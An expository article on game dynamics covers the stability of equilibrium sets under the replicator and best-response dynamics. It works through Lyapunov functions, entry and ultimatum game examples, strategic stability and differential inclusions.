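# Stability of Sets of Equilibria in Game Dynamics: Lyapunov Functions, Differential Inclusions and LaSalle's Invariance Principle

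## Games, learning rules and the stability of a single point

Classical game theory looks for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Game dynamics studies how play changes over time when players, who may start far from equilibrium, adjust their strategies according to a rule. The rule may describe natural selection among animals, commuters switching routes after delays, or learning algorithms playing against one another. The two main questions are whether adjustment leads to equilibrium and whether play returns there after a small disturbance.

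The standard tool for the question about disturbances comes from the thesis on the stability of motion that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defended in Kharkiv in 1892. Its basic form concerns a single point. In many games, however, the equilibria form a connected set, or one can prove only that play approaches some set of states. Stability theory for such sets relies on differential inclusions, which are laws of motion that allow several velocities at one state, and on LaSalle's invariance principle, which uses a function that never increases over time but may sometimes stay constant. Both build on the theory for a single point and on a few games.

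### Games and their equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players and, for each player $i$, a finite set of actions and a payoff function $u_i$ that assigns a number to every combination of all players' actions. A mixed strategy $x_i$ is a probability distribution over player $i$'s actions, and $x_{ia}$ is the probability of action $a$. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A state $x$ consists of one mixed strategy for each player, and the state space is the set of all states. For two players with two actions each, two probabilities $(p,q)$ determine the state, so the state space is a square.

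Payoffs at a mixed state are expected payoffs. Write $u_i(a;x_{-i})$ for the payoff of player $i$ from action $a$ while the others keep to $x$. A state $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy alone:

$$u_i(x^*) \ge u_i(a;x^*_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a.$$

An equilibrium is strict if every player has exactly one best reply, so that any change of strategy by one player lowers that player's payoff. Strict equilibria are always pure, because a player who randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent among all the actions they use and so has more than one best reply. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, add that strict equilibria are the only ones that stay exactly where they are when the payoffs change slightly.

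Much of the theory replaces the small group of players with a large population whose members each use a pure strategy. The state $x$ lists the fraction $x_a$ of the population using each strategy $a$. A population game assigns a payoff $F_a(x)$ to each strategy at each state, and $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use has the highest payoff available. In the simplest case, as Sandholm (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, members meet in random pairs and play a game with payoff matrix $A$, where $A_{ab}$ is the payoff of $a$ against $b$, so $F(x)=Ax$. Other population games do not involve pairwise meetings. In a model of road traffic, the payoff of a route is minus the delay on it, and the delay depends on how many drivers share each stretch of road.

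### Zero-sum, potential and contractive games

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, $u_1(x)+u_2(x)=0$. When members of one population meet to play such a game, the matrix satisfies $A=-A^{\top}$. Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal stakes is the usual example, with rows and columns in that order:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&1\\ 1&0&-1\\ -1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its only equilibrium is the uniform mixture $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$.

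In a potential game one common function $\Phi$ records every player's gain from a change of strategy:

$$u_i(b;x_{-i})-u_i(a;x_{-i})=\Phi(b;x_{-i})-\Phi(a;x_{-i}).$$

For a population game the corresponding condition is $\partial f/\partial x_a=F_a(x)$ for some function $f$ of the state. Traffic models of the kind just described satisfy it. So does any game in which both members of a pair always receive the same payoff, such as Sandholm's "123 Coordination":

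$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ 0&2&0\\ 0&0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad f(x)=\tfrac12\left(x_1^2+2x_2^2+3x_3^2\right).$$

This little game has seven equilibria. Three are pure, and there is one mixture for each combination of two or three strategies.

A population game is contractive if

$$(y-x)^{\top}\big(F(y)-F(x)\big)\le 0\quad\text{for all states }x,y,$$

and strictly contractive if equality holds only when $x=y$. Suppose the population moves from $x$ to $y$. The inequality means that the strategies which gained users have, on a weighted average, lost payoff relative to those which lost users. Crowding is bad for whoever joins the crowd. Older papers use the name "stable games"; Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, note the change of vocabulary, which avoids some confusion with the stability of states. An example from *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022) is Rock-Paper-Scissors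 in which a win brings 3 and a loss costs only 2:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2&3\\ 3&0&-2\\ -2&3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here the left side of the inequality equals $-\tfrac12\sum_a (y_a-x_a)^2$, which is negative whenever $x$ and $y$ differ. The equilibria of a contractive game form a convex set, as Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025) recall in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, and a strictly contractive game has only one equilibrium.

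The classes overlap. A zero-sum matrix makes the left side zero for every pair of states, so zero-sum games satisfy the contractive condition with equality. The 3-and-2 version of Rock-Paper-Scissors is contractive but has no potential function. 123 Coordination has a potential function but is not contractive, because moving users from strategy 2 to strategy 1 raises the payoff of 1 and lowers that of 2.

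### How players adjust

The best-known game dynamic is the replicator dynamic, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection:

$$\dot x_a=x_a\Big(F_a(x)-\sum_b x_bF_b(x)\Big).$$

The dot denotes the rate of change over time. Each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Imitation leads to the same equation. Let each member now and then observe another member at random and, if that member's strategy has the higher payoff, copy it with probability proportional to the payoff difference. The net flow between strategies $a$ and $b$ is then $x_ax_b(F_a-F_b)$, and summing over $b$ gives the replicator equation. In a finite game each player has a separate copy of it:

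$$\dot x_{ia}=x_{ia}\big(u_i(a;x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big).$$

A strategy with share zero stays at zero, because there is nobody playing it to copy. Every pure state is therefore a rest point, a state where the dynamic does not move, even if it is not a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a rest point.

Under the best-response dynamic, the state moves straight towards a current best reply, as if players were switching to that reply at a steady rate. Fictitious play is the discrete-time counterpart, in which players meet repeatedly and each best-responds to the past frequencies of the others' actions. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys these models together. The replicator dynamic is an ordinary differential equation, the best-response dynamic is a differential inclusion because best replies need not be unique, and fictitious play is a difference equation.

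A player's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the total payoff the player received. A no-regret learning rule ensures that average regret per period is at most zero in the long run, whatever the other players do. The replicator dynamic is such a rule in continuous time. If a player adds up the past payoffs of each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these totals, the player's mixed strategy follows the replicator equation exactly. Computer scientists call the discrete-time version multiplicative weights. It belongs to the "follow the regularised leader" family, in which a player maximises accumulated payoff minus a penalty that discourages extreme choices.

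### What stability of a point means

Let $x^*$ be a rest point. It is Lyapunov stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close to it, meaning that for every neighbourhood $V$ of $x^*$ there is a neighbourhood $U$ of $x^*$ such that paths starting in $U$ never leave $V$. It is attractive if all paths starting in some neighbourhood of it converge to it. A rest point with both properties is asymptotically stable.

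Lyapunov stability and attractivity do not imply each other. In equal-stakes Rock-Paper-Scissors, the single-population replicator dynamic runs in closed loops around the uniform mixture. A path that starts near the mixture stays near it but does not converge to it, so the mixture is Lyapunov stable but not attractive. A point moving round a circle with angle $\theta$ and speed $\dot\theta=1-\cos\theta$ shows that the converse also fails. Every path converges to $\theta=0$, but one that starts just past $\theta=0$ must first travel almost all the way round the circle, so the rest point is attractive but not stable.

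### Lyapunov's method

The equations of motion usually cannot be solved explicitly. Lyapunov's method instead uses a function $V$ of the state that is zero at $x^*$, positive at all other nearby states, and never rises along a path. Such a function proves that $x^*$ is stable. On any small sphere around $x^*$, $V$ has a smallest value $m>0$, and sufficiently close to $x^*$ it is below $m$. A path that starts there cannot reach the sphere, because $V$ would have to rise to at least $m$. If $V$ strictly falls everywhere near $x^*$ except at $x^*$, the point is also attractive. If a path starting close to $x^*$ did not converge to it, $V$ would level off at some positive value along the path. The path would then remain in a region where $V$ falls at no less than some fixed positive rate, so $V$ would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

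A 2×2 coordination game shows the method at work. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, uses the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\ 0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let two separate players play it, choosing the first action with probabilities $p$ and $q$. For the first player, the first action has payoff $2q$ and the second $1-q$, a difference of $3q-1$. The replicator equations are

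$$\dot p=p(1-p)(3q-1),\qquad \dot q=q(1-q)(3p-1).$$

The equilibria are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, both strict, and the mixed state $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. To test $(1,1)$, take $V=-\ln p-\ln q$. It is zero at $(1,1)$ and positive elsewhere, and along any path

$$\dot V=-(1-p)(3q-1)-(1-q)(3p-1).$$

This is negative whenever $p$ and $q$ both exceed $\tfrac13$, except at $(1,1)$. At $p=0.9$, $q=0.8$, for instance, $V$ is 0.329 and falls at a rate of 0.48. So $(1,1)$ is asymptotically stable. When the players start level at one half, the equation has an exact solution, with these values:

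| Time | $p=q$ | $V$ | $\dot V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.386 | −0.500 |
| 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.713 | −0.660 |
| 2.05 | 0.90 | 0.211 | −0.340 |
| 3.33 | 0.99 | 0.020 | −0.039 |

As the path approaches $(1,1)$, $V$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-2t}$, where 2 is the payoff a player loses by deviating alone from that point. Strict equilibria always attract at an exponential rate of this kind, which *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) derives by linearising the equation. This method works only near the equilibrium. At $p=q=0.3$, $V$ rises at a rate of 0.14 and the path heads for $(0,0)$.

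The function came from a general formula, $\sum_a x^*_a\ln(x^*_a/x_a)$, which measures how remote the current state is from the target $x^*$. When $x^*$ is pure only one term per player survives. For any strict equilibrium with actions $a_i^*$ this gives $V=-\sum_i\ln x_{ia_i^*}$, and

$$\dot V=-\sum_i\big(u_i(a_i^*;x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big).$$

Close to the equilibrium, $a_i^*$ is still each player's only best reply, so every bracket is positive unless that player already uses $a_i^*$ alone, and $V$ falls. As *Net gains in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) points out, a drawback of the formula is that one has to know the limit state $x^*$ before writing it down.

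### Only strict equilibria pass

When several players move separately under the replicator dynamic, a state is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, so no mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable as a single point. Boone and Mertikopoulos describe this equivalence as part of the "folk theorem" of evolutionary game theory. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) extends the "only if" half to the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family, for games without a certain kind of payoff tie.

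The reason is easiest to see for an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. Flokas and colleagues track the players' accumulated payoffs instead of their strategies. The payoff of each action depends on what the other players do and not on the player's own mixture, so a player's accumulated payoffs don't directly affect their own growth. The flow therefore preserves the volume of any set of starting points, though the set may stretch and bend. Asymptotic stability would require a set of starting points around the equilibrium to shrink onto one point, which volume preservation rules out.

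This argument does not apply to a population that plays against itself, because its payoffs depend on its own shares. In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals contest a resource and each either displays or escalates. Let the resource be worth 2, let an injury reduce an animal's payoff by 4, and let $x$ be the share that displays. The one-population equation is then $\dot x=x(1-x)(1-2x)$, and the mixed equilibrium $x=\tfrac12$ is asymptotically stable. If the two roles belong to separate players who display with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the equations become $\dot p=p(1-p)(1-2q)$ and $\dot q=q(1-q)(1-2p)$. The mixed equilibrium $p=q=\tfrac12$ is now a saddle, and from $p=0.51$, $q=0.49$ the first player drifts towards always displaying and the second towards always escalating.

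Whether an equilibrium is stable also depends on the dynamic. Sandholm compares five standard dynamics in one-population Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal stakes. Play cycles under the replicator dynamic but reaches the uniform mixture from every starting state under the other four, which include the best-response dynamic. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) calls an equilibrium learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one dynamic that moves towards currently better replies. In generic symmetric two-player games with a single population, an equilibrium is learnable if it meets a topological condition. Roughly half the equilibria meet this condition, and these can include mixed equilibria.

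When players move separately under the replicator dynamic and its relatives, however, virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, already took this as known and turned to the stability of sets. In many games there is little choice but to study sets. Two-player Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, has no strict equilibrium, so none of its states is asymptotically stable.

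## Why the target is sometimes a set of equilibria

Many games lack an asymptotically stable state because their equilibria are not isolated. Each equilibrium has others arbitrarily close to it, and together they form a line, a face or a more complicated connected set. This reason is simpler than the one in Rock-Paper-Scissors and depends little on the choice of dynamic. A maximal connected set of Nash equilibria is called an equilibrium component, so an isolated equilibrium is a component with one member.

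In road traffic, for example, drivers may travel from one town to another through a third, choosing on each half of the trip between two identical roads, one northern and one southern, where delays grow with the number of cars. In equilibrium, every road carries half the drivers, but these equal loads do not determine how many drivers take each of the four routes. If a share $s$ takes the northern road both times, then $\tfrac12-s$ go north and then south, $\tfrac12-s$ go south and then north, and $s$ go south both times. Every $s$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$ gives an equilibrium.

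A rest point $x^*$ cannot be asymptotically stable if every neighbourhood of it contains other rest points. Asymptotic stability would require some neighbourhood from which all paths converge to $x^*$, but that neighbourhood contains another rest point, and a path that starts there stays there. This argument holds for every dynamic under which equilibria are rest points. The useful question for such games is therefore whether the component of equilibria as a whole is stable, meaning that paths that start near it stay near it and their distance from it goes to zero.

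### A stable edge with no stable point to aim at

The smallest example has one population and three strategies. Strategies 1 and 2 always earn 1 and strategy 3 always earns 0, whatever the others do. The average payoff is then $1-x_3$, and the replicator dynamic becomes

$$\dot x_1=x_1x_3,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2x_3,\qquad \dot x_3=-x_3(1-x_3).$$

The Nash equilibria are the states with $x_3=0$, which form one edge of the triangle of states. Strategies 1 and 2 grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio $x_1/x_2$ never changes. The odds $x_3/(1-x_3)$ shrink in proportion to $e^{-t}$. A population that starts at $(0.3,\,0.1,\,0.6)$ has 1% of its members using strategy 3 at time 5 and converges to $(0.75,\,0.25,\,0)$.

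The edge thus attracts every state with $x_3<1$, but no point on it attracts a neighbourhood. If a twentieth of the population at $(0.75,\,0.25,\,0)$ moves from strategy 1 to strategy 2, play stays at $(0.70,\,0.30,\,0)$, because the two strategies earn the same payoff. Each point is still Lyapunov stable, because a small push leads to a small permanent displacement. Under the best-response dynamic, even Lyapunov stability can fail. Every mixture of 1 and 2 is a best reply, so $x_3$ must fall, but the ratio of 1 to 2 may change in any way and a path can move along the edge.

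Because strategies 1 and 2 are duplicates, merging them collapses the edge to a point, and the ordinary theory applies. Most components do not come from duplicates, so they cannot be simplified this way.

### The entry game

An entrant decides whether to enter a market, and an incumbent decides whether to fight if entry occurs. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Fight | Accommodate |
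|---|---|---|
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Fighting and accommodating give the incumbent the same payoff when nobody enters, but they are not duplicates because their payoffs differ when somebody does. Let $x$ be the probability of entry and $y$ the probability of fighting. The payoff from entering is $1-2y$, so staying out is optimal for the entrant whenever $y\ge\tfrac12$. The equilibria are the segment with $x=0$ and $y\ge\tfrac12$, and the state $x=1$, $y=0$, where the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates.

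Game theorists have traditionally favoured the single state. The segment relies on the incumbent's threat to fight, which is not credible because fighting after entry loses the incumbent 2. The state with entry is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the players' plans remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. It is also strict, and hence asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic.

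The dynamic treats the segment less simply. The equations are

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(1-2y),\qquad \dot y=-2x\,y(1-y).$$

Dividing one by the other and integrating shows that the quantity

$$K=\frac{y(1-y)}{(1-x)^2}$$

stays constant along every path in which $x<1$. This is enough to find where any path ends. Start with a little entry, $x=0.001$, and a fight probability of $y=0.6$. Then $K=0.2405$, and the path must reach $x=0$ where $y(1-y)=0.2405$, that is, at $y\approx0.598$. Entry dies out before the incumbents have changed much. Now start at $x=0.001$ and $y=0.51$. Here $K=0.2504$, but $y(1-y)$ can never exceed 0.25, so no point with $x=0$ lies on the path. Entry first falls slightly, to about 0.0008, while the fight probability slides below one half. From then on entry pays and grows, and play ends at the equilibrium with entry.

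Every point of the segment with $y>\tfrac12$ is Lyapunov stable, but the segment is not stable as a set, because play can start arbitrarily close to its end at $y=\tfrac12$ and travel to the opposite corner of the square. When $x$ is small, the critical fight probability is about $\tfrac12+\sqrt{x/2}$, so with one entrant in a thousand it is already 0.522. Play still converges to the segment from every state with $y>\tfrac12$ and $(1-x)^2\ge4y(1-y)$. These states make up $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\pi}{8}$, or about 11%, of the square.

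Small disturbances can also add up. Suppose play rests at $x=0$, $y=0.6$, and from time to time a burst of entry raises $x$ to 0.001, with enough time between bursts for play to settle again. Each burst lowers $y$ slightly because fighting entry is costly for the incumbents. After twenty bursts $y$ has fallen to about 0.514, and the twenty-first sends play to the equilibrium with entry. The Lyapunov stability of the individual points does not prevent this, because it limits the effect of one disturbance, not of a sequence of them.

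### Drift in the ultimatum game

In that example all the disturbances push in one direction. If incumbents also make random changes, the outcome depends on the balance between the disturbances. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson worked this out in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995) for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder refuses. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the responder accepts anything and the proposer offers next to nothing. The game has many other Nash equilibria, in which responders would refuse low offers, so proposers don't make them.

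Their simplified version has the same structure as the entry game. A high offer, which responders always accept, gives each player 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if accepted, and gives both 0 if refused. Write $h$ for the share of proposers who offer high and $a$ for the share of responders who would accept a low offer. High offers are a best reply when $a\le\tfrac23$, so the component is the segment with $h=1$ and $a\le\tfrac23$. Gale and colleagues proved that, without noise, the subgame-perfect state is the only asymptotically stable point, and every point of the segment except its end at $a=\tfrac23$ is Lyapunov stable.

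They then let a small fraction $\delta_1$ of proposers and $\delta_2$ of responders misread the game and pick either action with equal probability. Near the segment two forces act on the responders. Misguided proposers make a few low offers, which reward responders who accept. Misguided responders pull $a$ towards one half. When proposers' payoff losses balance their noise, the share of low offers is about $\delta_1/\big(2(2-3a)\big)$. Substituting this into the balance for responders gives, for small noise,

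$$\frac{\delta_2}{\delta_1}=\frac{a(1-a)}{(2-3a)(2a-1)}.$$

For $a$ between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac23$, the right side is never smaller than $3+2\sqrt2\approx5.8$. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the equation has no solution, and play drifts along the segment until it leaves it at the end and goes to the subgame-perfect state. If responders are noisier, there are two solutions. The lower one is a new asymptotically stable point and the upper one is a saddle. At a ratio of ten they lie at $a\approx0.53$ and $a\approx0.64$. Only the ratio of the noise levels enters the formula, so the result holds however small both of them become.

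For the full game the authors computed paths numerically. The sum was 40 units, the possible offers ran from 1 to 40, and each responder had a minimum acceptable offer. All strategies started equally common, and errors fell evenly on all strategies. Each cell gives the most common offer once play had settled:

| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
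| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Play reaches the subgame-perfect offer of 1 only when proposers are much noisier than responders. When responders are at least ten times as noisy as proposers, the offer is 9, a little over a fifth of the sum. Even in the cases that end at 1, play first seemed to stop at an offer of 7 or 9, and only a finer measurement showed that it was still moving. So a path can spend a long time near a component that it eventually leaves.

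Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be noisier than proposers because people attend less carefully to a game when less is at stake, and near the subgame-perfect state a responder loses almost nothing by refusing. When they made each population's noise depend on its stakes in this way, all sixteen parameter settings they tried led to an offer of 9, with responders two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers.

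As the authors stress, the size of the offer deserves little weight, because it changes if the errors fall on different strategies. If the proposer's gain from an accepted low offer is 5 instead of 3, low offers are the best reply to an evenly split responder population, and the extra stable point vanishes at any ratio of noise levels. The calculation also doesn't match laboratory play closely. In the earliest experiment the authors cite, the most common offer was half the money, and they attribute such generosity to norms that people bring from ordinary bargaining. Their account fits better with the Best Shot game, where one of two players ends up paying for a public good and laboratory play comes close to subgame perfection. In their simplified version of that game, the component is too short for evenly distributed errors to hold play nearby.

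The same mechanism applies in other games. Payoffs do not move the population along a component, so even the tiniest perturbation decides the direction of movement. In *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, Binmore and Samuelson (1999) extend this to learning models in general and give a sufficient condition for drift to create strongly stable rest points near a component. The choice of dynamic also matters, because the stable point in the ultimatum game requires responders to react weakly to weak incentives. Gale and colleagues therefore exclude pure best-reply dynamics, under which the smallest advantage of accepting makes all responders switch.

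In the three-strategy example, play stays near the edge under small amounts of noise. If a small fraction $\delta$ of members choose strategies at random, $x_3$ settles near $\delta/3$, while strategies 1 and 2 drift slowly towards equal shares. Noise biased towards strategy 2 would move the point where play settles towards 2. For an asymptotically stable set, drift determines only where on the set play ends up, whereas in the entry game it also determines whether play stays near the segment.

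### Set-valued solutions without any dynamics

Game theorists had also arrived at sets of equilibria without considering an adjustment process. In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) asked which equilibria are self-enforcing among fully rational players. They listed conditions that a solution should meet, including backward induction (it should be consistent with reasoning from the end of the game), iterated dominance (it should not depend on strategies that no sensible player would use) and invariance (it should be the same for two descriptions of what is strategically the same game). No rule that picks single equilibria can satisfy all the conditions.

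One of their examples, which Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, reproduce, needs only a small table:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The row player should choose T, which is better than M and B whatever the column player does. The column player is then indifferent between L and R. If we delete B as dominated, L is never worse than R and sometimes better, so a cautious column player chooses L. If we delete M instead, the same reasoning leads to R. The prediction therefore depends on which dominated strategy we delete first. The set of equilibria in which the row player chooses T contains both outcomes.

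This set also has the dynamic property that its individual points lack. Under the replicator dynamic, the share of T goes to one from any state in which some row players use it. The column players' gain from L is proportional to the share of M minus the share of B, so their final mixture depends on whether M or B was more common along the way. As in the three-strategy example, play reliably approaches the set, but where in the set it ends up depends on its history.

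Invariance leads to a second conflict. The example is a zero-sum game, so the table needs only the row player's payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 |
| M | 2 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 2 |

Suppose the row player also has a gamble that gives T's payoffs with probability $\alpha$ and M's otherwise. The row player could already produce this gamble by randomising between T and M, so adding it should change nothing. But if the row player moves first and decides whether to play T before choosing among the other strategies, backward induction requires the column player to choose L with probability $(4-3\alpha)/(8-4\alpha)$. This is close to one half for small $\alpha$, 0.42 for $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and close to one quarter for $\alpha$ near 1. All these equilibria lie in one component, in which the row player plays T and the column player chooses L with any probability between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$.

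Hillas and Kohlberg conclude that it is a mistake to demand a single point. A player who stays with T need not know exactly what the opponent would do, only that the opponent's mixture makes T the best choice. The same holds for the entrant who stays out. All points of the segment lead to the same observable outcome and differ only in a plan that nobody carries out. Hillas and Kohlberg call their own understanding of the issue "very incomplete and sketchy", and they acknowledge that the exact mixture does matter if there is a third player whose best action depends on it.

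A large enough set will satisfy almost any stability requirement, and the set of all states is trivially stable. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore require the set to be minimal. They call a closed set of equilibria strategically stable if every slightly perturbed version of the game, in which players cannot avoid small mistakes, has an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property. Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, notes that they proposed several concepts of this general form. The definition above can produce sets in several pieces. For the table with T, M and B above, it yields the two states (T, L) and (T, R) without the mixtures between them, since L is the best reply when mistakes lean towards M, and R is the best reply when they lean towards B. Later versions require connected sets.

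Strategic stability concerns changes to the game and dynamic stability concerns changes to the state, so they need not agree. They disagree in the entry game. Once every strategy is played with some small probability, accommodating is strictly better than fighting and entering is strictly better than staying out, so no perturbed game has an equilibrium near the segment. The segment therefore fails Kohlberg and Mertens's test. But with enough noise on the responders' side, Gale and colleagues find an asymptotically stable point near the corresponding segment of their game. They reject the requirement of robustness against every conceivable mistake because they see no reason why people should be adapted to kinds of noise they have rarely met.

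### Are connected equilibria a rarity?

If a game's payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one it has finitely many equilibria, so each is isolated. Games with a continuum of equilibria therefore have measure zero, and one might object that they can be ignored. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection against its own theorem, which rests on a game whose equilibria form a closed six-sided loop.

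The objection fails for the entry game. Its table has four cells but only three outcomes, because the incumbent's plan makes no difference after Out, so the two entries in the Out row are always equal. If the entrant's payoffs change slightly, say to −1.1 from a fight and 0.95 from accommodation, the segment of equilibria remains, though it now begins at $y=0.46$. In general, any game with a sequence of moves has strategies that differ only at points play may never reach. Such strategies tie in the payoff table when play doesn't reach those points, whatever the payoffs at the ends of the game. The objection holds when the payoffs in each cell can be changed independently, but this is rarely true of real games. The objection also fails for the traffic example, which has no sequence of moves. Small changes to the delay on each road slightly change the loads on the roads, but the four routes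 can still share those loads in infinitely many ways.

Suppose we perturb the payoffs in each cell separately. Let the incumbent get 2.01 instead of 2 when it plans to fight and the entrant stays out, perhaps because an aggressive posture has some tiny benefit of its own. The segment disappears, leaving two strict equilibria, one with entry and one without, and a mixed equilibrium at $x\approx0.005$, $y=\tfrac12$. If the incumbent gets 1.99 instead, only the equilibrium with entry remains. The set of equilibria now depends on the sign of a payoff difference too small to measure.

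Even then, over moderate periods, play moves close to the old segment and then drifts slowly along it. With the cost of 0.01 and negligible entry, the fight probability obeys $\dot y=-0.01\,y(1-y)$ and needs about 40 units of time to fall from 0.6 to 0.5. At $y=0.6$, entry shrinks at a rate of about 0.2, so a burst of entry fades long before then. The isolated equilibria determine where play ends up as time goes to infinity, but a near-continuum can still be the better description of what happens before that.

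### Zero-sum games

A two-player zero-sum game has a value $v$. The row player can guarantee a payoff of at least $v$, and the column player can prevent the row player from getting more. A row strategy is optimal if it earns at least $v$ against every column. Each of these requirements is linear in the strategy's probabilities, so any weighted average of two optimal row strategies is also optimal. The same holds for the column player. The equilibria are all the pairs of an optimal row strategy and an optimal column strategy, so they form a single convex set, possibly just a point.

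The set of equilibria therefore cannot have a second component, as it does in the entry game, or close into a loop. The invariance example above has value 1, and its equilibria form the segment on which the row player plays T and the column player plays L with probability between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$.

The two games also differ at the end of that segment. In the zero-sum game, if the probability of L rises to 0.76, M earns 1.04 while T earns 1, so the share of row players using M grows if any already use it. But against M, column players lose 2 when they choose L and gain 2 when they choose R. They therefore move towards R, the probability of L drops below $\tfrac34$, M loses its advantage, and play returns to the segment. In the entry game, incumbents respond to growing entry by fighting less, which raises the payoff to entry further and drives play away.

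## Differential inclusions and the definition of a stable set

Under the replicator dynamic exactly one path leaves each state, so it is clear what it means for play to stay near a component of equilibria and approach it. Under the best-response dynamic many paths can leave the same state, some towards the component and others away from it, so the definition of a stable set must specify which paths have to stay near the set and approach it. The definition should also cover sets that contain no equilibrium, because play can settle into a cycle.

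### Ties and the best-response dynamic

Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced the best-response dynamic in 1991, and Josef Hofbauer developed it in 1995. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, derives it from a population whose members get chances to revise their strategy at a steady rate and switch to one that is best at that moment. While strategy $a$ alone is best, the velocity at state $x$ is $e_a-x$, where $e_a$ is the state in which everybody plays $a$. The state therefore moves in a straight line towards $e_a$, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$.

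If several strategies tie for the highest payoff, the members who revise may divide among them in any proportions. Let $\mathrm{BR}(x)$ be the set of all mixtures that use only strategies with the highest payoff at $x$. The best-response dynamic is

$$\dot x\in \mathrm{BR}(x)-x.$$

In a finite game, each player $i$ follows the best-response dynamic $\dot x_i\in \mathrm{BR}_i(x_{-i})-x_i$. This is a differential inclusion, written with $\in$ instead of an equals sign, because the right side is a set of velocities.

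Replacing the differential inclusion with an ordinary equation by fixing a rule for ties can leave no solution, as the Hawk–Dove game shows. With the payoffs given earlier, displaying is the best reply when fewer than half the population displays, and escalating is the best reply when more than half does. The share $x$ of displayers therefore has velocity $1-x$ below $\tfrac12$ and $-x$ above it. A population that starts at $x=0.2$ reaches $\tfrac12$ at time $\ln 1.6\approx0.47$. Suppose that at exactly $\tfrac12$ a rule sends everyone who revises to displaying, so that the velocity there is $\tfrac12$. The path cannot rise, because the velocity just above $\tfrac12$ is negative, and it cannot fall, because the velocity just below $\tfrac12$ is positive. It cannot stay at $\tfrac12$ either, because the velocity there is not 0, so no path continues from this state. If the members who revise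 may split evenly, the velocity 0 becomes available and the population stays at the equilibrium.

### When solutions exist

*Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) gives the standard theory of the differential inclusion $\dot x\in F(x)$, where $F$ assigns a set of velocities to each point $x$. It assumes that $F$ has a closed graph, that each $F(x)$ is nonempty, compact and convex, and that there is a constant $c$ such that $\|v\|\le c(1+\|x\|)$ for every $x$ and every $v\in F(x)$.

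A closed graph means that if states $x_n$ converge to $x$ and velocities $v_n$ in $F(x_n)$ converge to $v$, then $v$ belongs to $F(x)$. As a result, the limit of a sequence of solutions is again a solution, which most proofs in the theory rely on.

Convexity means that averages of permitted velocities are also permitted. A path that switches ever faster between two velocities moves, in the limit, with an average of the two. In the Hawk–Dove game, only such an average lets the path continue. The growth condition prevents a solution from becoming infinite in finite time, as the solution of $\dot x=x^2$ starting at 1 does at time 1. Compactness follows from the other assumptions, since the closed graph makes each $F(x)$ closed and the growth condition makes it bounded.

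The best-response dynamic satisfies these conditions. At every state, at least one strategy is best, and the mixtures of the best strategies form a corner, an edge or a larger face of the state space, which is compact and convex. Because payoffs are continuous, a strategy that is best at every state in a convergent sequence is also best at the limit. Benaïm and colleagues extend the dynamic to points outside the state space by using the best replies at the nearest state.

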